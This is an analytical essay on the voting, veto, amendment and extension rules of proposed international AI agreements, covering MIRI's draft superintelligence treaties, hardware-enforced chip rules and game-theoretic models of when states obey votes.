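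He describes the note as work in progress that he does not plan to continue, and thinks the specifics are almost certainly wrong. He worries that the proposed body would be more bureaucratic, make worse decisions and concentrate more power than well-regulated private companies. He has become more hesitant since first writing the note, partly because he now thinks it more likely that ordinary commercial incentives will make AI systems safe. He also concedes that the choice of founders is unjust to most of the world's people, and defends it only as perhaps the best feasible option.

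Forethought's earlier study of Intelsat lists some differences that weaken the comparison. AGI would have far greater military importance than communications satellites, so the United States might refuse to share it, and US export laws might hinder sharing. Governments also paid for much of the early satellite research, while private companies lead AI development and own nearly all the specialised chips. The study does not claim that a joint project is desirable, and allows that it might be better not to centralise AGI development at all.

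Some people would prefer governments to buy shares in existing AI companies. The companies' leaders and investors would probably resist this less than a public project that might displace them. Critics object that buying shares would make the founders of risky companies extremely rich, an objection that applies less to MacAskill's plan.

Cost is another problem. Intelsat's members planned to spend $200 million. MacAskill expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade, and wants the project's runs to be several times larger than they would otherwise be. The United States would have to provide about half the money, and Congress has taken years to approve much smaller commitments to the IMF.

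American dependence on allies, by contrast, has grown. The United States needed no foreign technology to build its satellites, but it relies on Dutch machines and Taiwanese factories for its most advanced chips. Its partners could therefore demand more than the Europeans could in 1964. This might produce a fairer agreement, although the talks would probably take longer.

Intelsat's renegotiation may be the hardest part to copy. In 1964 both sides expected the American lead to shrink, so the United States had little to gain by holding on to its majority. A country that controlled the first AGI might instead see its lead grow, and Forethought accepts that the United States would then be less willing to give up later influence. MacAskill's draft sets a deadline for the new arrangements but has no rule for what happens if the members miss it. If the interim terms continued, as Intelsat's would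 have, the United States could keep its 52% by refusing to agree to anything else.

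## Draft AI agreements that need every leading state's approval

MacAskill's project would build advanced AI under the joint control of several governments. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in Berkeley, California, wants governments to stop anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at all mental tasks, until they know how to do it safely. In autumn 2025 its researchers published two drafts of an agreement to do this. The drafts differ mainly in who would control the agreement.

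MIRI's *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published in September, would let any party block an amendment. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, published in November by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), would give that power only to the United States and China.

Both drafts limit AI training by the number of arithmetic operations (floating-point operations, or FLOP) it takes. They ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, took about three times that to train. The drafts allow runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP under supervision, and smaller runs without it.

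| | September 2025 | November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Council | 15 states: the five permanent members of the Security Council and ten elected members | The United States and China, which may add others |
| New training limit | A majority of the council, if there is no consensus within 24 hours | Either council member can veto it |
| Amendment | Every party must accept it, or none may reject it within 90 days of the council recommending it | Both council members must agree; other parties may only make recommendations |
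| Supervised training run | Goes ahead if the agency does not reply within 30 days or ask for more time | Needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors |
| Budget | All parties contribute | Council members contribute |

### The September draft

The September draft gives the five permanent members guaranteed seats on the council but no veto there. If all fifteen members vote, changing the training limits takes eight votes, so the ten elected members could do it over the objections of the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France. The five could not block the vote by staying away either, because the quorum is ten. Even choosing the Director-General, who runs the agency's technical staff, takes only a two-thirds majority, or ten of the fifteen votes.

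MIRI reserves the five seats because the same five countries are the Non-Proliferation Treaty's nuclear-weapon states, and it thinks that treaty would probably have failed from the start without them. History only partly supports this, since China and France did not join until 1992.

Amendments are much harder, because a third of the parties must support considering one and then every party must accept it. Any party could therefore block an amendment, whether it is the United States or Malta. MIRI wanted to protect the treaty from short-term pressure to relax it, and cites the Non-Proliferation Treaty as a precedent. But MIRI describes that treaty's amendment rule as approval by a majority of the parties, leaving out the vetoes. MIRI's unanimity rule is stricter than a majority rule with or without those vetoes.

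The 90-day route is a little easier because silence counts as consent. A legislature that took years to act, as the US Congress did over the IMF, would not hold up an amendment. But a cautious government might reject the amendment if it could not get its legislature's approval within 90 days.

MIRI wrote this version for a world in which many governments already recognise the danger and want to join. The main drawback, which MIRI mentions in its notes, is that a central agency needs a lot of trust. Governments might not want to give it so much authority, or might suspect that its most powerful members controlled it. MIRI also describes an alternative that starts with the United States and China and adds other states later. The November draft is close to that alternative.

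### A council of two

Scher and colleagues give two main reasons for the smaller council. Requiring fewer consents makes the agreement easier to change, which matters because AI develops quickly. The council also reflects which countries lead in AI. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that a pause by the United States alone would gain only about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. A pause by both countries might last a couple of years before someone else caught up. The agreement therefore cannot start without the United States and China, and it also needs other countries to join.

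Council decisions require consensus. The technical staff, now called the Coalition Technical Body, can update definitions and methods, but either state can veto its actions. The council may invite other parties to its discussions and show them sensitive information, but they cannot vote.

The council can add members. MIRI's *Summary* of the November draft describes it as "initially and perhaps ultimately" the United States and China. Scher and colleagues deliberately leave open who else might join, and expect states to negotiate membership according to their bargaining power. Each new member would have a veto under the consensus rule, so the two founders would have to give up some of the flexibility they wanted to gain wider support.

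An amendment takes effect for everyone when the two council members agree on it. Other parties may recommend changes through the Director-General, which the council must consider but need not adopt. If India joined and later disliked an amendment, it could not vote against it or stay under the old text. It would have to accept the amendment or leave, and leaving takes a year and means giving up its larger groups of AI chips. Under the Antarctic Treaty, parties whose consent isn't needed for amendments must also accept them or leave, but they don't have to hand over equipment when they leave.

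Some states without a vote would still have considerable leverage, especially Taiwan and the Netherlands, because of their role in making advanced chips. An agreement that must control chip production could hardly work if either country refused to cooperate. Both drafts suggest that Taiwan could accept inspections without signing, as it does for its nuclear facilities.

MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) compares such an agreement, run jointly by two rivals, to wartime alliances such as the one between Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union against Nazi Germany. States that distrust each other have often cooperated against something they feared more. Such alliances usually last only as long as the threat, and MIRI also intends its agreement to be temporary.

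The comparison helps explain why the two states might sign, but it offers less reassurance about how they would make decisions afterwards. In the essay's scenario, one state is fairly confident that superintelligence would kill everyone, while the other has only enough doubt to hesitate. They might well agree on the original limits but could easily disagree about whether to tighten them when new evidence appeared, and the less worried state could then block the change.

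### The thirty-day rule

Both drafts let the Director-General immediately change the training limits, the size at which chip clusters need monitoring, or the boundaries of restricted research if waiting would pose a security risk. The change expires after thirty days unless the council approves it, which in the November draft requires both the United States and China to agree.

Suppose researchers discover a training method ten times as efficient as existing ones, so a run of 10²³ operations can produce a model that used to take 10²⁴. On 1 March the Director-General lowers the limit from 10²⁴ to 10²³ to compensate. One of the two council members, A, has a company waiting to start a run of 5 × 10²³ operations and thinks the evidence for the new method is weak. The other, B, wants to keep the lower limit.

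The company must wait through March. A then withholds its approval, and on 31 March the limit returns to 10²⁴. The change lapses by default, so A does not need anyone else's support. Under the September draft, the lower limit would stay in force if a majority of the council approved it, even if A and B both voted against it.

B can still stop the company. Under the November draft, every run between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations needs written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and either side may refuse. B's inspectors could reject the run of 5 × 10²³ operations and any others like it. B could therefore enforce the lower limit alone, one run at a time, except for any kinds of training that the technical body had exempted without B objecting.

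The lapse would do more harm if the emergency involved smaller runs. Suppose the Director-General had also lowered the threshold for supervision from 10²² to 10²¹. Once that change lapsed, runs between those two figures would need neither a report nor anyone's approval, so B could not block them by refusing approval. Changes to the size of monitored clusters or the boundaries of research have the same weakness.

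The expiry rule keeps an unelected official from imposing long-lasting restrictions that governments reject. MIRI acknowledges in its notes on the September draft that political leaders may be reluctant to give technical experts so much power, and that experts may not trust politicians to settle technical questions. Scher and colleagues also worry that overzealous officials could inconvenience the public for little benefit. Thirty days gives governments time to look at the evidence, but not much time for the United States and China to resolve a dispute.

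Ordinary technical changes seem to have the opposite default. The technical body may make these changes, subject to the council's veto, so they stand unless A or B objects. If A is slow to decide, an ordinary change therefore stays in force but an emergency one lapses. This is a little odd, since the Director-General considered the emergency changes too urgent to delay.

The draft needs clearer wording on two other points. Each council member has a general veto over the technical body's decisions, with no explicit exception for emergencies, so A might be able to cancel the lower limit on 2 March instead of waiting for it to lapse. The draft also does not bar the Director-General from reissuing the same change on 31 March. Repeated reissues could keep an emergency limit in force indefinitely, at least until A used its veto.

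The emergency power also depends on having a Director-General. The council appoints one for four years and can renew the term once, and both decisions need the agreement of A and B. Either state could leave the post empty by rejecting every candidate. But neither could dismiss a sitting Director-General alone, because recall is also a council decision.

### An agreement without an end date

The November agreement as a whole has no end date, so the parties never have to vote on extending it. The same is true of the September text. A disagreement between the United States and China affects each part of the agreement differently.

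| What they disagree about | What happens under the November draft |
|---|---|
| The agreement as a whole | It continues |
| An amendment | The text stays as it is |
| An emergency change after thirty days | It lapses |
| A training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations | It does not start |

Either state can therefore keep the basic ban in place. If China came to believe that researchers had made superintelligence safe but the United States did not, the ban would continue. Scher and colleagues expect that the halt may need to last for decades. They suggest that governments might lift it once researchers have a years-long record of solving problems in alignment, which means making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. But their draft includes no such test, so the decision would depend on the two governments' judgment at the time.

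All parties would meet every three years to review the agreement. They could pressure the council at these meetings but could not end the halt or change its terms, because only the council can amend the agreement.

A party can withdraw if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. It must give twelve months' notice, compared with three under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. During that year it must move its larger chip clusters and chip-making equipment to a place the council approves, or make them permanently unusable. After withdrawing, it would still face sanctions or even military action if it tried to build superintelligence. These conditions are meant to deter withdrawal, but it is hard to see how the other parties could enforce them against the United States or China without a serious conflict.

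The draft has no rule for what happens to the council if one of its two members leaves. On a literal reading, the remaining member would be the whole council and could amend the agreement alone. The other parties would then have even less protection, although the agreement would already have lost much of its purpose.

Scher and colleagues mention stronger barriers to withdrawal that they left out of the draft. Under one of them, new AI chips would need continuing approval from several states to keep running. If a country left, the others could stop approving its chips. Such a system would raise the question of extension much more often, because the states would have to keep renewing their approval.

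### Chips that run only under current rules

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, work out how states might make those decisions. They wrote the report for ARIA, a British government research funder. In their scheme, each AI chip has an extra processor that checks what the chip is doing against a set of rules. The rules might, for instance, prevent a chip from training a model above a certain size unless the model had passed safety tests.

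The simplest version works as follows:

1. A small group of major states or blocs, which Aarne and Petrie call approvers, must all sign any change to the rules. The signatures are digital codes that a chip can check, and the manufacturer builds the list of approvers into the chip.
2. Each set of rules has an expiry date, perhaps three months away. Early versions might last only a month, so that engineers could correct mistakes quickly.
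3. A smaller number of approvers, such as a majority, can sign to prolong the existing rules.
4. If nobody prolongs or replaces the rules before they expire, the chips stop working.

Each approver is a designated party for rule changes because it can block them. The chips themselves enforce the decision, so a state cannot free its existing chips from the rules by announcing that it has left the agreement. A country that can make its own chips could still leave gradually by producing ordinary ones, but the other states would have time to react.

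Expiry dates make sure that everyone adopts new rules. Without them, a state could agree to stricter rules and put off installing them. But expiry here has the opposite effect from MIRI's thirty-day rule. When an emergency limit lapses under the November draft, companies are allowed to do more, whereas when the chip rules lapse, they aren't allowed to do anything, even if every government finds the existing rules acceptable. A state that can block an extension of the chip rules therefore has far more leverage than A had in the earlier example.

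### One, two or three signatures

How much leverage each approver has depends on the number of signatures needed to prolong the rules. If there are *n* approvers and *m* must sign, it takes *n* − *m* + 1 refusals to let the rules expire. With three approvers, this gives:

| Signatures needed to prolong | Refusals needed to let the rules expire | Who can hold the system hostage |
|---|---|---|
| One | Three | Nobody, unless all three refuse |
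| Two | Two | Any two, against the third |
| Three | One | Any one, against the other two |

Suppose states A and B want stricter rules and state C refuses to sign them. If one state's signature is enough to extend the old rules, C can keep them in force indefinitely. The chips would keep running, but A and B would have little to bargain with.

If two signatures are necessary, C needs one from A or B. They can tell C to accept the stricter rules or lose the use of its chips. They could just as easily demand something unrelated, such as access to C's technology, which would be hold-up. But letting the rules expire would also shut down A's and B's own chips, so the threat is most convincing if C depends on AI more than they do, or if A and B care a lot about the new rules.

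If all three must sign, any one of A, B and C can make the same threat alone. One unresolved dispute among them could then stop AI chips everywhere, so Aarne and Petrie propose letting fewer approvers extend the rules.

If only one signature is required, however, C could secretly sign an extension of the old rules after all three states have agreed on stricter ones, and use it in some of its data centres. The chips there could not detect that newer rules existed. Requiring more signatures makes this harder, because C would need an accomplice. Another possible remedy is a signing device that numbers each approval in order and will not sign two conflicting ones, though Aarne and Petrie leave the details to further research.

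A majority rule is probably the best of the three options for a group of three, but it would not help a council of only the United States and China. Both would have to vote for an extension, so either could let the rules expire by refusing. The only alternative would be to let either state extend them alone. A majority rule protects better against expiry when there are five approving states, because three would have to refuse, but all five would then have to agree on every change.

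Aarne and Petrie also consider letting a fixed number of votes, *k* out of *n*, change the rules, so that no single approver could block a change. States could have different numbers of votes, and some large companies might negotiate a vote for themselves. But a majority could then write rules against one country, for example by slowing down a type of chip that mainly that country uses, so a major state would want enough votes to block a change on its own. Aarne and Petrie put this number at *n* − *k*, but blocking a change takes *n* − *k* + 1 votes.

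They also see an argument for being able to overrule a single state, which could be useful if that state was becoming dangerously dominant. Governments might accept this if none of them knew which one would be overruled, but that seems less likely while the United States and China are clearly ahead. Aarne and Petrie suggest that a bloc of smaller countries could act as one approver, which would give them some say without adding dozens of vetoes.

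### Whose view of the risk prevails

Aarne and Petrie point out that unanimity tends to let the most risk-tolerant approver set the rules. A new restriction can be only as strict as that state will accept. Adding approvers makes it more likely that at least one is relaxed about the risk.

This is true when the existing rules are loose and the approvers are deciding whether to tighten them. Suppose the current limit on training is 10²⁷ operations, and A would prefer 10²⁴, B 10²⁵ and C 10²⁶. All three will sign a reduction to 10²⁶, but C will refuse to go further. If the limit starts at 10²³ instead, all three will want to raise it, but A will refuse to go above 10²⁴, so the most cautious state gets its way under the same voting rule. Both outcomes assume that somebody can prolong the old limit if the three states disagree.

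The starting point is therefore very important. MIRI's November draft begins with a strict limit, which the more cautious of the two governments can preserve, but the other can block attempts to tighten it. Aarne and Petrie describe a similar possibility for chips, in which governments react to a major AI accident by banning nearly all large-scale computing and then gradually permit the kinds they have judged safe. They also worry that starting strictly could leave too little room to add restrictions later if the rules could only become looser.

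Some people might welcome one state's power to stop everything, because AI development could affect all of humanity and it may seem reasonable to require every major power's consent before it continues. On this view, a state can legitimately refuse to prolong the rules to demand more safety or a fairer distribution of the benefits. Aarne and Petrie think this would be more practical if the veto covered only chips used for research and development. Chips that run existing AI systems, especially in critical services, could keep working under separate rules.

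A restrictive fallback would have a similar effect. When the current rules expired, the chips would switch to a permanent set of basic rules instead of stopping. These would allow any small enough computation, and perhaps most uses of AI other than frontier research. Aarne and Petrie compare this to a bill of rights, because the approvers could not later take those uses away.

With a good enough fallback, the approvers might not need a separate procedure for extending the rules, because one state's refusal would interrupt frontier research but leave most businesses running. States might also be more willing to give up their veto over changes, since a government that disliked new rules could let its chips fall back to the basic set. The major powers would probably still object to being shut out of frontier research indefinitely. Aarne and Petrie also expect the fallback to be very difficult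 to build into the first generation of such chips, so early agreements might have to rely on extending the rules.

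## Should extending an AI agreement require the leading states' consent?

MIRI's drafts have no end date, so their parties would never vote on an extension. Governments that are less sure about limiting AI may want a trial period first, as several negotiators of the Non-Proliferation Treaty did. Suppose the United States, China and forty-eight other states agree to limit the size of AI training runs for five years. They would need a rule for what happens in the sixth year, including whether the United States or China should be able to decide that alone.

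### Four rules under two defaults

In the table's middle column, the limit lapses unless the members vote to extend it. In the right-hand column, it continues unless they vote to end it. The required majorities are shares of all fifty members, so staying away has the same effect as voting no.

| Rule | Lapses without a decision | Continues without a decision |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimity | Any one member can end it; preserving it takes all 50 | Any one member can preserve it; ending it takes all 50 |
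| Simple majority | Any 25 members can end it; preserving it takes 26 | Any 25 members can preserve it; ending it takes 26 |
| Majority including both leaders | The United States, China or any 25 members can end it; preserving it takes both leaders and 24 others | The United States, China or any 25 members can preserve it; ending it takes both leaders and 24 others |
| Double majority of leaders and others | The United States, China or any 24 of the others can end it; preserving it takes both leaders and 25 others | The United States, China or any 24 of the others can preserve it; ending it takes both leaders and 25 others |

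The default matters least under a simple majority, where it decides the outcome only if the members split evenly or too many abstain. It matters much more under the other three rules, because a single state can block a decision.

With two leaders, the double majority is almost the same as requiring both to agree, because a majority of two is two. The only difference is that an extension needs 25 of the other states instead of 24. With three leaders, any two would form a majority and none could block alone. Drafters who want the leaders' support without giving each of them a veto could therefore add a third member to the group. The United States and China might well refuse, since either could then be outvoted by the other and a smaller power.

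Even a simple majority rule would give the leading states some protection, because one with many friends among the members may not need a formal veto. To block an extension, it would need 24 other members to vote with it. China has 36 fellow members in the World AI Cooperation Organization, which it launched in Shanghai in July 2026, according to SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that the United States has 23 fellow signatories in Pax Silica, a group that aims to secure the supply of chips and minerals. Neither group is a voting bloc, and Kazakhstan belongs to both.

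### The case for requiring consent

A government that leads in AI gives up more than most by accepting a limit, and it can't know whether it will still support the limit in five years. A veto over extension ensures that the limit will bind it no longer than it agrees to. This could make it more willing to sign and help it persuade a doubtful legislature.

The nuclear powers accepted a majority vote on extending the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but that treaty mainly restrained other states. A limit on AI training would mainly restrain the leading AI states, so they may still want assurance that it can't be extended without their consent. They would probably see an extension as more like a new obligation, which an amendment could also create, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty lets the nuclear powers veto amendments.

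The other main argument is that an extension without the leading states may achieve little, because it would restrain only the states least able to break the limit. Tanner and colleagues cite a United Nations scientific panel's estimate that the United States has roughly 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China 15%. If the other forty-eight states extended the limit by themselves, it would cover at most a tenth of that computing power.

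This argument is stronger for the United States than for China. An extension that only China rejected could still cover up to 85% of the computing power, although the United States would be unlikely to accept a limit that its main rival did not. An extension without a leading state could also keep inspectors and technical definitions in place until that state returned. The coffee agreement kept its organisation and statistics for years after its members dropped export quotas. A shared definition of a training run might also be worth keeping, although it would not slow AI development.

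A right to withdraw would also protect the leading states. A majority couldn't hold them to the limit for long, so they wouldn't need the power to end it for everyone else.

### The case against

If the limit lapses by default, each leading state can ask for something in return for its consent. Miettinen and Vanberg (2023), in *Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining*, modelled negotiators who can announce that they will reject any offer below a chosen minimum. Each announcement binds with a certain probability. When everyone has to agree, at least one equilibrium (a stable pattern of behaviour) always wastes some of the possible gains. Equilibria without waste exist only if the announcements are likely enough to bind and there are few enough negotiators. This supports giving a veto to two states instead of fifty, but it doesn't rule out wasteful stand-offs between the two.

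Some hard demands would not be hold-up. The United States tightened its restrictions on exports of advanced AI chips to China just before the two countries' presidents met in November 2026, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). China might make its consent to an extension depend on looser restrictions. Because chips determine how much AI a country can train, that demand would have some connection to the merits, unlike a demand for lower tariffs on cars. A treaty could require a leading state to give reasons for refusing, but the disputes over Antarctic membership suggest that a government can usually find a respectable reason.

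A leading state might also fail to consent without meaning to. The US Congress has twice taken years over IMF reforms that the administration supported. If extending the AI limit needed a vote in Congress and the limit lapsed by default, a delay caused by a crowded legislative calendar could end the limit for all fifty members. Drafters could reduce this risk by counting silence as consent, so that a leading state could block an extension only by objecting before a deadline. They should do the same for any inspectorate, or one refusal could close it while the limit stayed in force, as happened to the North Korea panel.

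One objection to giving the leading states a veto is that it freezes today's ranking of states. This objection is serious if the treaty names those states, but less so if it designates the leading states separately for each extension. A state would then keep its veto only while it kept its lead, and no amendment would be needed to remove it.

The other forty-eight members may also see a two-state veto as illegitimate, since AI accidents and misuse could harm them too. Tanner and colleagues report that in the consultations before the United Nations' first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in July 2026, governments were the only group to put building countries' capacity first, while most other groups put safety first. Many governments apparently worry about being left behind, and might suspect the leading states would use a veto to protect their lead.

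Supporters of a veto can answer that the leaders couldn't extend the limit without at least 24 other states. This answer is weaker if the limit continues by default. One leader could then keep it in force, perhaps to hold back competitors, even if the other 49 members decided it had become unnecessary. Those members would have to leave the agreement one by one.

### When states obey a vote they have lost

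No court or police force can make the United States or China obey a majority. Maggi and Morelli (2003), in *Self Enforcing Voting in International Organizations*, worked out when states would obey anyway. In their model, members face a new proposal for joint action in every round, and each round has the same steps:

1. Each member learns whether the action would cost it a little or a lot. If everyone takes part, each member receives a benefit *B*, which is more than the low cost but less than the high one.
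2. The members vote.
3. If the proposal passes, each member decides whether to take part. The action fails if even one stays out.
4. If a member defects after losing a vote, cooperation ends permanently.

A member that loses a vote can avoid a loss by defecting, but it then gives up the gains from all future rounds. It therefore obeys only if

*high cost* − *B* ≤ *δ* ÷ (1 − *δ*) × *U*

Here *U* is the average gain per member in each round under the voting rule. The discount factor *δ*, between 0 and 1, measures how much a member values the next round compared with the present one. It is lower when governments are unstable or decisions are rare.

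For example, suppose three states each get a benefit of 10 from joint action. The cost to each is 4 or 18, with equal probability and independently of the others. Action is worthwhile for the group when two states favour it, because they gain 6 each and the third loses 8, for a net gain of 4. The best rule therefore requires two votes out of three.

Under that rule, there is a one-in-eight chance that all three states gain, for a total of 18, and a three-in-eight chance that the total is 4. The average total is 3.75 per round, or 1.25 per state. Unanimity averages only 0.75 per state because it blocks any action that even one state opposes.

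But the outvoted state can save 8 by defecting. If *δ* is 0.9, future cooperation is worth 9 × 1.25 = 11.25 to it, so it obeys. If *δ* is 0.8, future cooperation is worth 4 × 1.25 = 5, so it defects. When *δ* is below about 0.865, the states do best with unanimity, which needs no enforcement because no state has to act against its own interest.

In the model, raising the required majority to anything short of unanimity doesn't help. An outvoted member loses just as much by obeying a three-quarters vote as a two-thirds vote, but the higher threshold blocks more worthwhile actions, which makes future cooperation less valuable.

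Maggi and Morelli also show that, for a middle range of discount factors (the weight states give to future payoffs), the best arrangement is unanimity for high-stakes issues and a majority for low-stakes ones. In an AI agreement, extending the training limit would be a large sacrifice for a state close to a breakthrough, whereas updating the definition of a training run usually would not. A government that thinks AI will soon give one country a lasting advantage may put little value on cooperation after that, so a large sacrifice now would be hard to enforce by majority vote.

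They also find that majority rule is easier to sustain among states that usually agree, even though such states could reach unanimity easily. Frequent agreement makes future cooperation more valuable, so a state that occasionally loses a vote is more willing to obey the result. The United States and China would need to agree about AI much of the time before either could safely rely on the other to accept losing a vote.

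In the model, a growing organisation may also switch from unanimity to majority rule, but never the reverse. An AI agreement could do the same by requiring the leading states' consent for the first extension and a majority for later ones. However, the founders would have to write the switch into the original text. The model assumes that every member is equally likely to benefit from a change of rule, whereas a real leading state would know that it was giving up a veto. The United States, for example, has kept its blocking share in the IMF for eighty years.

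The model assumes that members don't know which side of future issues they will be on, but the two AI leaders can partly predict this because a limit on large training runs will always affect them most. Maggi and Morelli discuss unequal power only in their conclusion. A powerful state has less to lose if the organisation breaks up, so the threat of lost cooperation restrains it less. They suspect, but do not prove, that in some conditions the best system would give vetoes only to the powerful members. This is probably the best theoretical argument for designated parties, but it applies better if the limit lapses by default, because a veto then ensures that no leader has to obey an extension it opposes. If the limit continues by default, a leader that wants to end it can be outvoted and must then be willing to obey, whether or not it has a veto.

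### The price of keeping a leader in

The leaders' right to withdraw affects how much a veto over extension is worth to them. Suppose one leader has pulled ahead during the first five years. It would lose 2 by staying under the limit for another term, in whatever units it uses to compare money, security and prestige. If the agreement lapses, it loses 0. If the agreement continues and the leader withdraws, it loses *c*, which might include sanctions, lost access to chips and damage to its reputation.

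If the extension needs the leader's consent, the leader can refuse and get 0, so the other members must offer it something worth at least 2 to win its consent. If a majority can extend the limit without the leader's consent, the leader must either stay and lose 2 or leave and lose *c*. It will then stay if the others offer at least 2 − *c*, and it will stay for nothing once *c* reaches 2.

| Cost of withdrawing, *c* | Least the others must offer if the leader's consent is required | Least they must offer if a majority can extend |
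|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 or more | 2 | 0 |

The consent rule makes no difference when a state can withdraw without loss, and little difference when the loss is small. It matters most when the loss would be so large that a majority could keep the leading state in the agreement against its will.

The example assumes that the leader gains as much by leaving the agreement as it would if the agreement lapsed for everyone. It might gain more by leaving if the others stayed under the limit while it moved ahead. If that raised its payoff by 1 and withdrawing lowered it by 0.5, the others would have to offer 2.5 under either rule, since a leader with a veto could also consent to the extension and then leave. The treaty could remove this advantage by releasing the other members from the limit as soon as a leader withdrew.

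Making it easier to keep the leader in is not always good, either. Suppose *c* is 1.5 and the other members together would gain only 1 from keeping the leader in. Under majority extension, they can do so by giving up 0.5. They come out ahead by 0.5, but the leader loses 1.5, so the group is worse off by 1 than if the agreement had lapsed. A consent rule would prevent this because the others wouldn't give up 2 for something worth 1 to them. However, this calculation leaves out people who have no vote, including future generations, whom a training limit might protect.

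In Maggi and Morelli's model, payments make majority rule sustainable in more cases, because winners can compensate losers. But the winners may refuse to pay afterwards, and a member that supports a proposal may vote against it to collect the compensation. A leading state could similarly claim that it would lose 4 by staying in the agreement when it would really lose 2. Other governments would struggle to check the claim because the evidence would be in secret research.

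Raising *c* makes extension easier to secure but signing less attractive. A leader that expects to have neither a veto nor a practical way to leave may never join. The founders therefore have to offer at least one of these, and a practical way to leave seems better. If a majority could extend the agreement and any member could leave after, say, a year's notice, a leader that wanted to escape the limit would have to make a public decision to leave. The other members would have time to respond, and inaction in Congress would keep the United States in the agreement instead of ending it for everyone.

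Neither this nor the consent rule would save an agreement that one leader was determined to leave, since the other would probably follow. If chips ran only under currently signed rules, *c* would be very high, and the leaders would have good reason to insist on a veto or on generous fallback rules.

### Whom to designate

If the founders require certain states' consent, they could name those states, set a test of computing power, or choose the states that supply advanced chips.

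| Method | Who would probably qualify now | How it would date |
|---|---|---|
| Named states | The United States and China | As soon as another state catches up or one of the two falls behind |
| At least 10% of the computing power in the largest AI supercomputers | The United States and China | Little, if someone measures it again before each extension |
| An essential role in chip supply | The United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, and perhaps Japan and South Korea | Over several years, as other countries build factories and equipment |

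Naming the United States and China would be simple, and five years is not long for a treaty. But the names would be hard to remove, because the two states would probably demand a veto over amendments as well.

A computing test adjusts automatically as countries' shares change, but the threshold determines which states get a veto. On the panel's estimates, a 20% threshold would give a veto to the United States alone. At 10%, China would also have one until its share fell by a third. All other countries together have about 10%, so at most two of them could qualify at 5%. China would probably not accept a 20% threshold, so in practice negotiators would choose the states first and then set a threshold to fit.

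The test would also reward states for building more AI supercomputers, an odd incentive in a treaty meant to restrain AI. Governments would have to agree on whether a data centre counts for the country where it stands or the country whose company owns it. Computing power is also an imperfect measure of leadership, since a state with better methods can do more with fewer chips. But the IAEA's experts could not agree on how to weight their indicators of nuclear progress, and AI changes faster than nuclear technology, so a single crude measure may be the only kind governments can agree on in time.

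Chip-supply states already have leverage without a formal veto, because they can refuse to sell. Requiring their consent would recognise this, but it would also let several more states block an extension for their own reasons. Taiwan would be a further problem, because China would object to treating it as a state, but a list of essential chip suppliers would make little sense without it. Even the American-led Pax Silica group has Taiwan's support only through a separate joint statement. It would be easier to give chip-supply states a role in monitoring chip sales and leave the extension vote to the general membership.

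The best choice is probably a computing test with a fixed date. The agreement's technical staff would measure each member's share of computing a year before the extension vote, and the result would apply only to that vote. This resembles the coffee agreement's yearly recalculation of votes. That agreement also capped each member's votes, but a cap would not help here because a state whose consent is required can block an extension however few votes it has.

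### Whether companies should have a say

Private companies do most advanced AI development, and governments increasingly invite them to international meetings. Tanner and colleagues report that France brought executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other firms to a working lunch with the G7 leaders in June 2026. The following month, a commission of about 44 members held its first meeting, with company executives sitting alongside heads of state and United Nations officials. In September, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were considering forming their own safety standards body, according to CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body* (2026).

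There is a precedent for giving companies a vote too, since Comsat, a private company, held the American votes in Intelsat. But Comsat was helping to run a satellite network, whereas AI companies would be voting on limits to their own products. Most of the leading firms are also American or Chinese, so a company veto would tend to give more power to states that already had a veto. A list of companies would probably also go out of date faster than a list of states, because firms merge, fail or lose their lead.

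AI companies know things that governments need to know, such as whether a new training method has made a limit too loose. The agreement could require officials to consult these companies before changing technical definitions, but give them no say in whether to extend it.

Governments would still have to make the companies comply. President Donald Trump's executive order of June 2026 sets up a voluntary system in which developers give the government up to thirty days' access to certain models before release, and it expressly rules out mandatory licensing. The United States would need stronger domestic rules to keep a promise to limit training, and companies could use their influence in Congress to oppose those rules. Companies may therefore have considerable say over an extension even though they have no vote on it.

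### Where diplomacy stands

In May 2026, hours before Trump met President Xi Jinping in Beijing, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, said the company would back an international AI body led by the United States with China as a member. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Floats Idea of Global AI Governance Body With US, China* (2026) reports that he compared the body to the IAEA and suggested building it by linking countries' AI safety institutes.

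The comparison does not specify a voting rule. American leadership could mean a veto, a majority of the votes as in MacAskill's project, or just the largest staff and budget. The IAEA gives no single state a veto over its decisions. China would be unlikely to join a body that the United States could direct alone. White House officials had also previously indicated they would reject worldwide governance of AI.

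OpenAI returned to the subject in September, when it called for a global coalition led by the United States, according to *OpenAI calls for global US-led coalition on AI safety* (Ruberry, 2026). *OpenAI proposes new ways to track AI misalignment risks* (Curi, 2026) reported that it released proposed international standards the same day.

The two governments held an AI dialogue that month, although Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). When Xi visited the White House on 24 September, he urged safeguards and Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). They still agreed to set up a channel for AI safety (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). China's account of the talks, summarised by Stan (2026) in *‘Always under human control’*, also mentioned continuing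 the dialogue and jointly preventing misuse.

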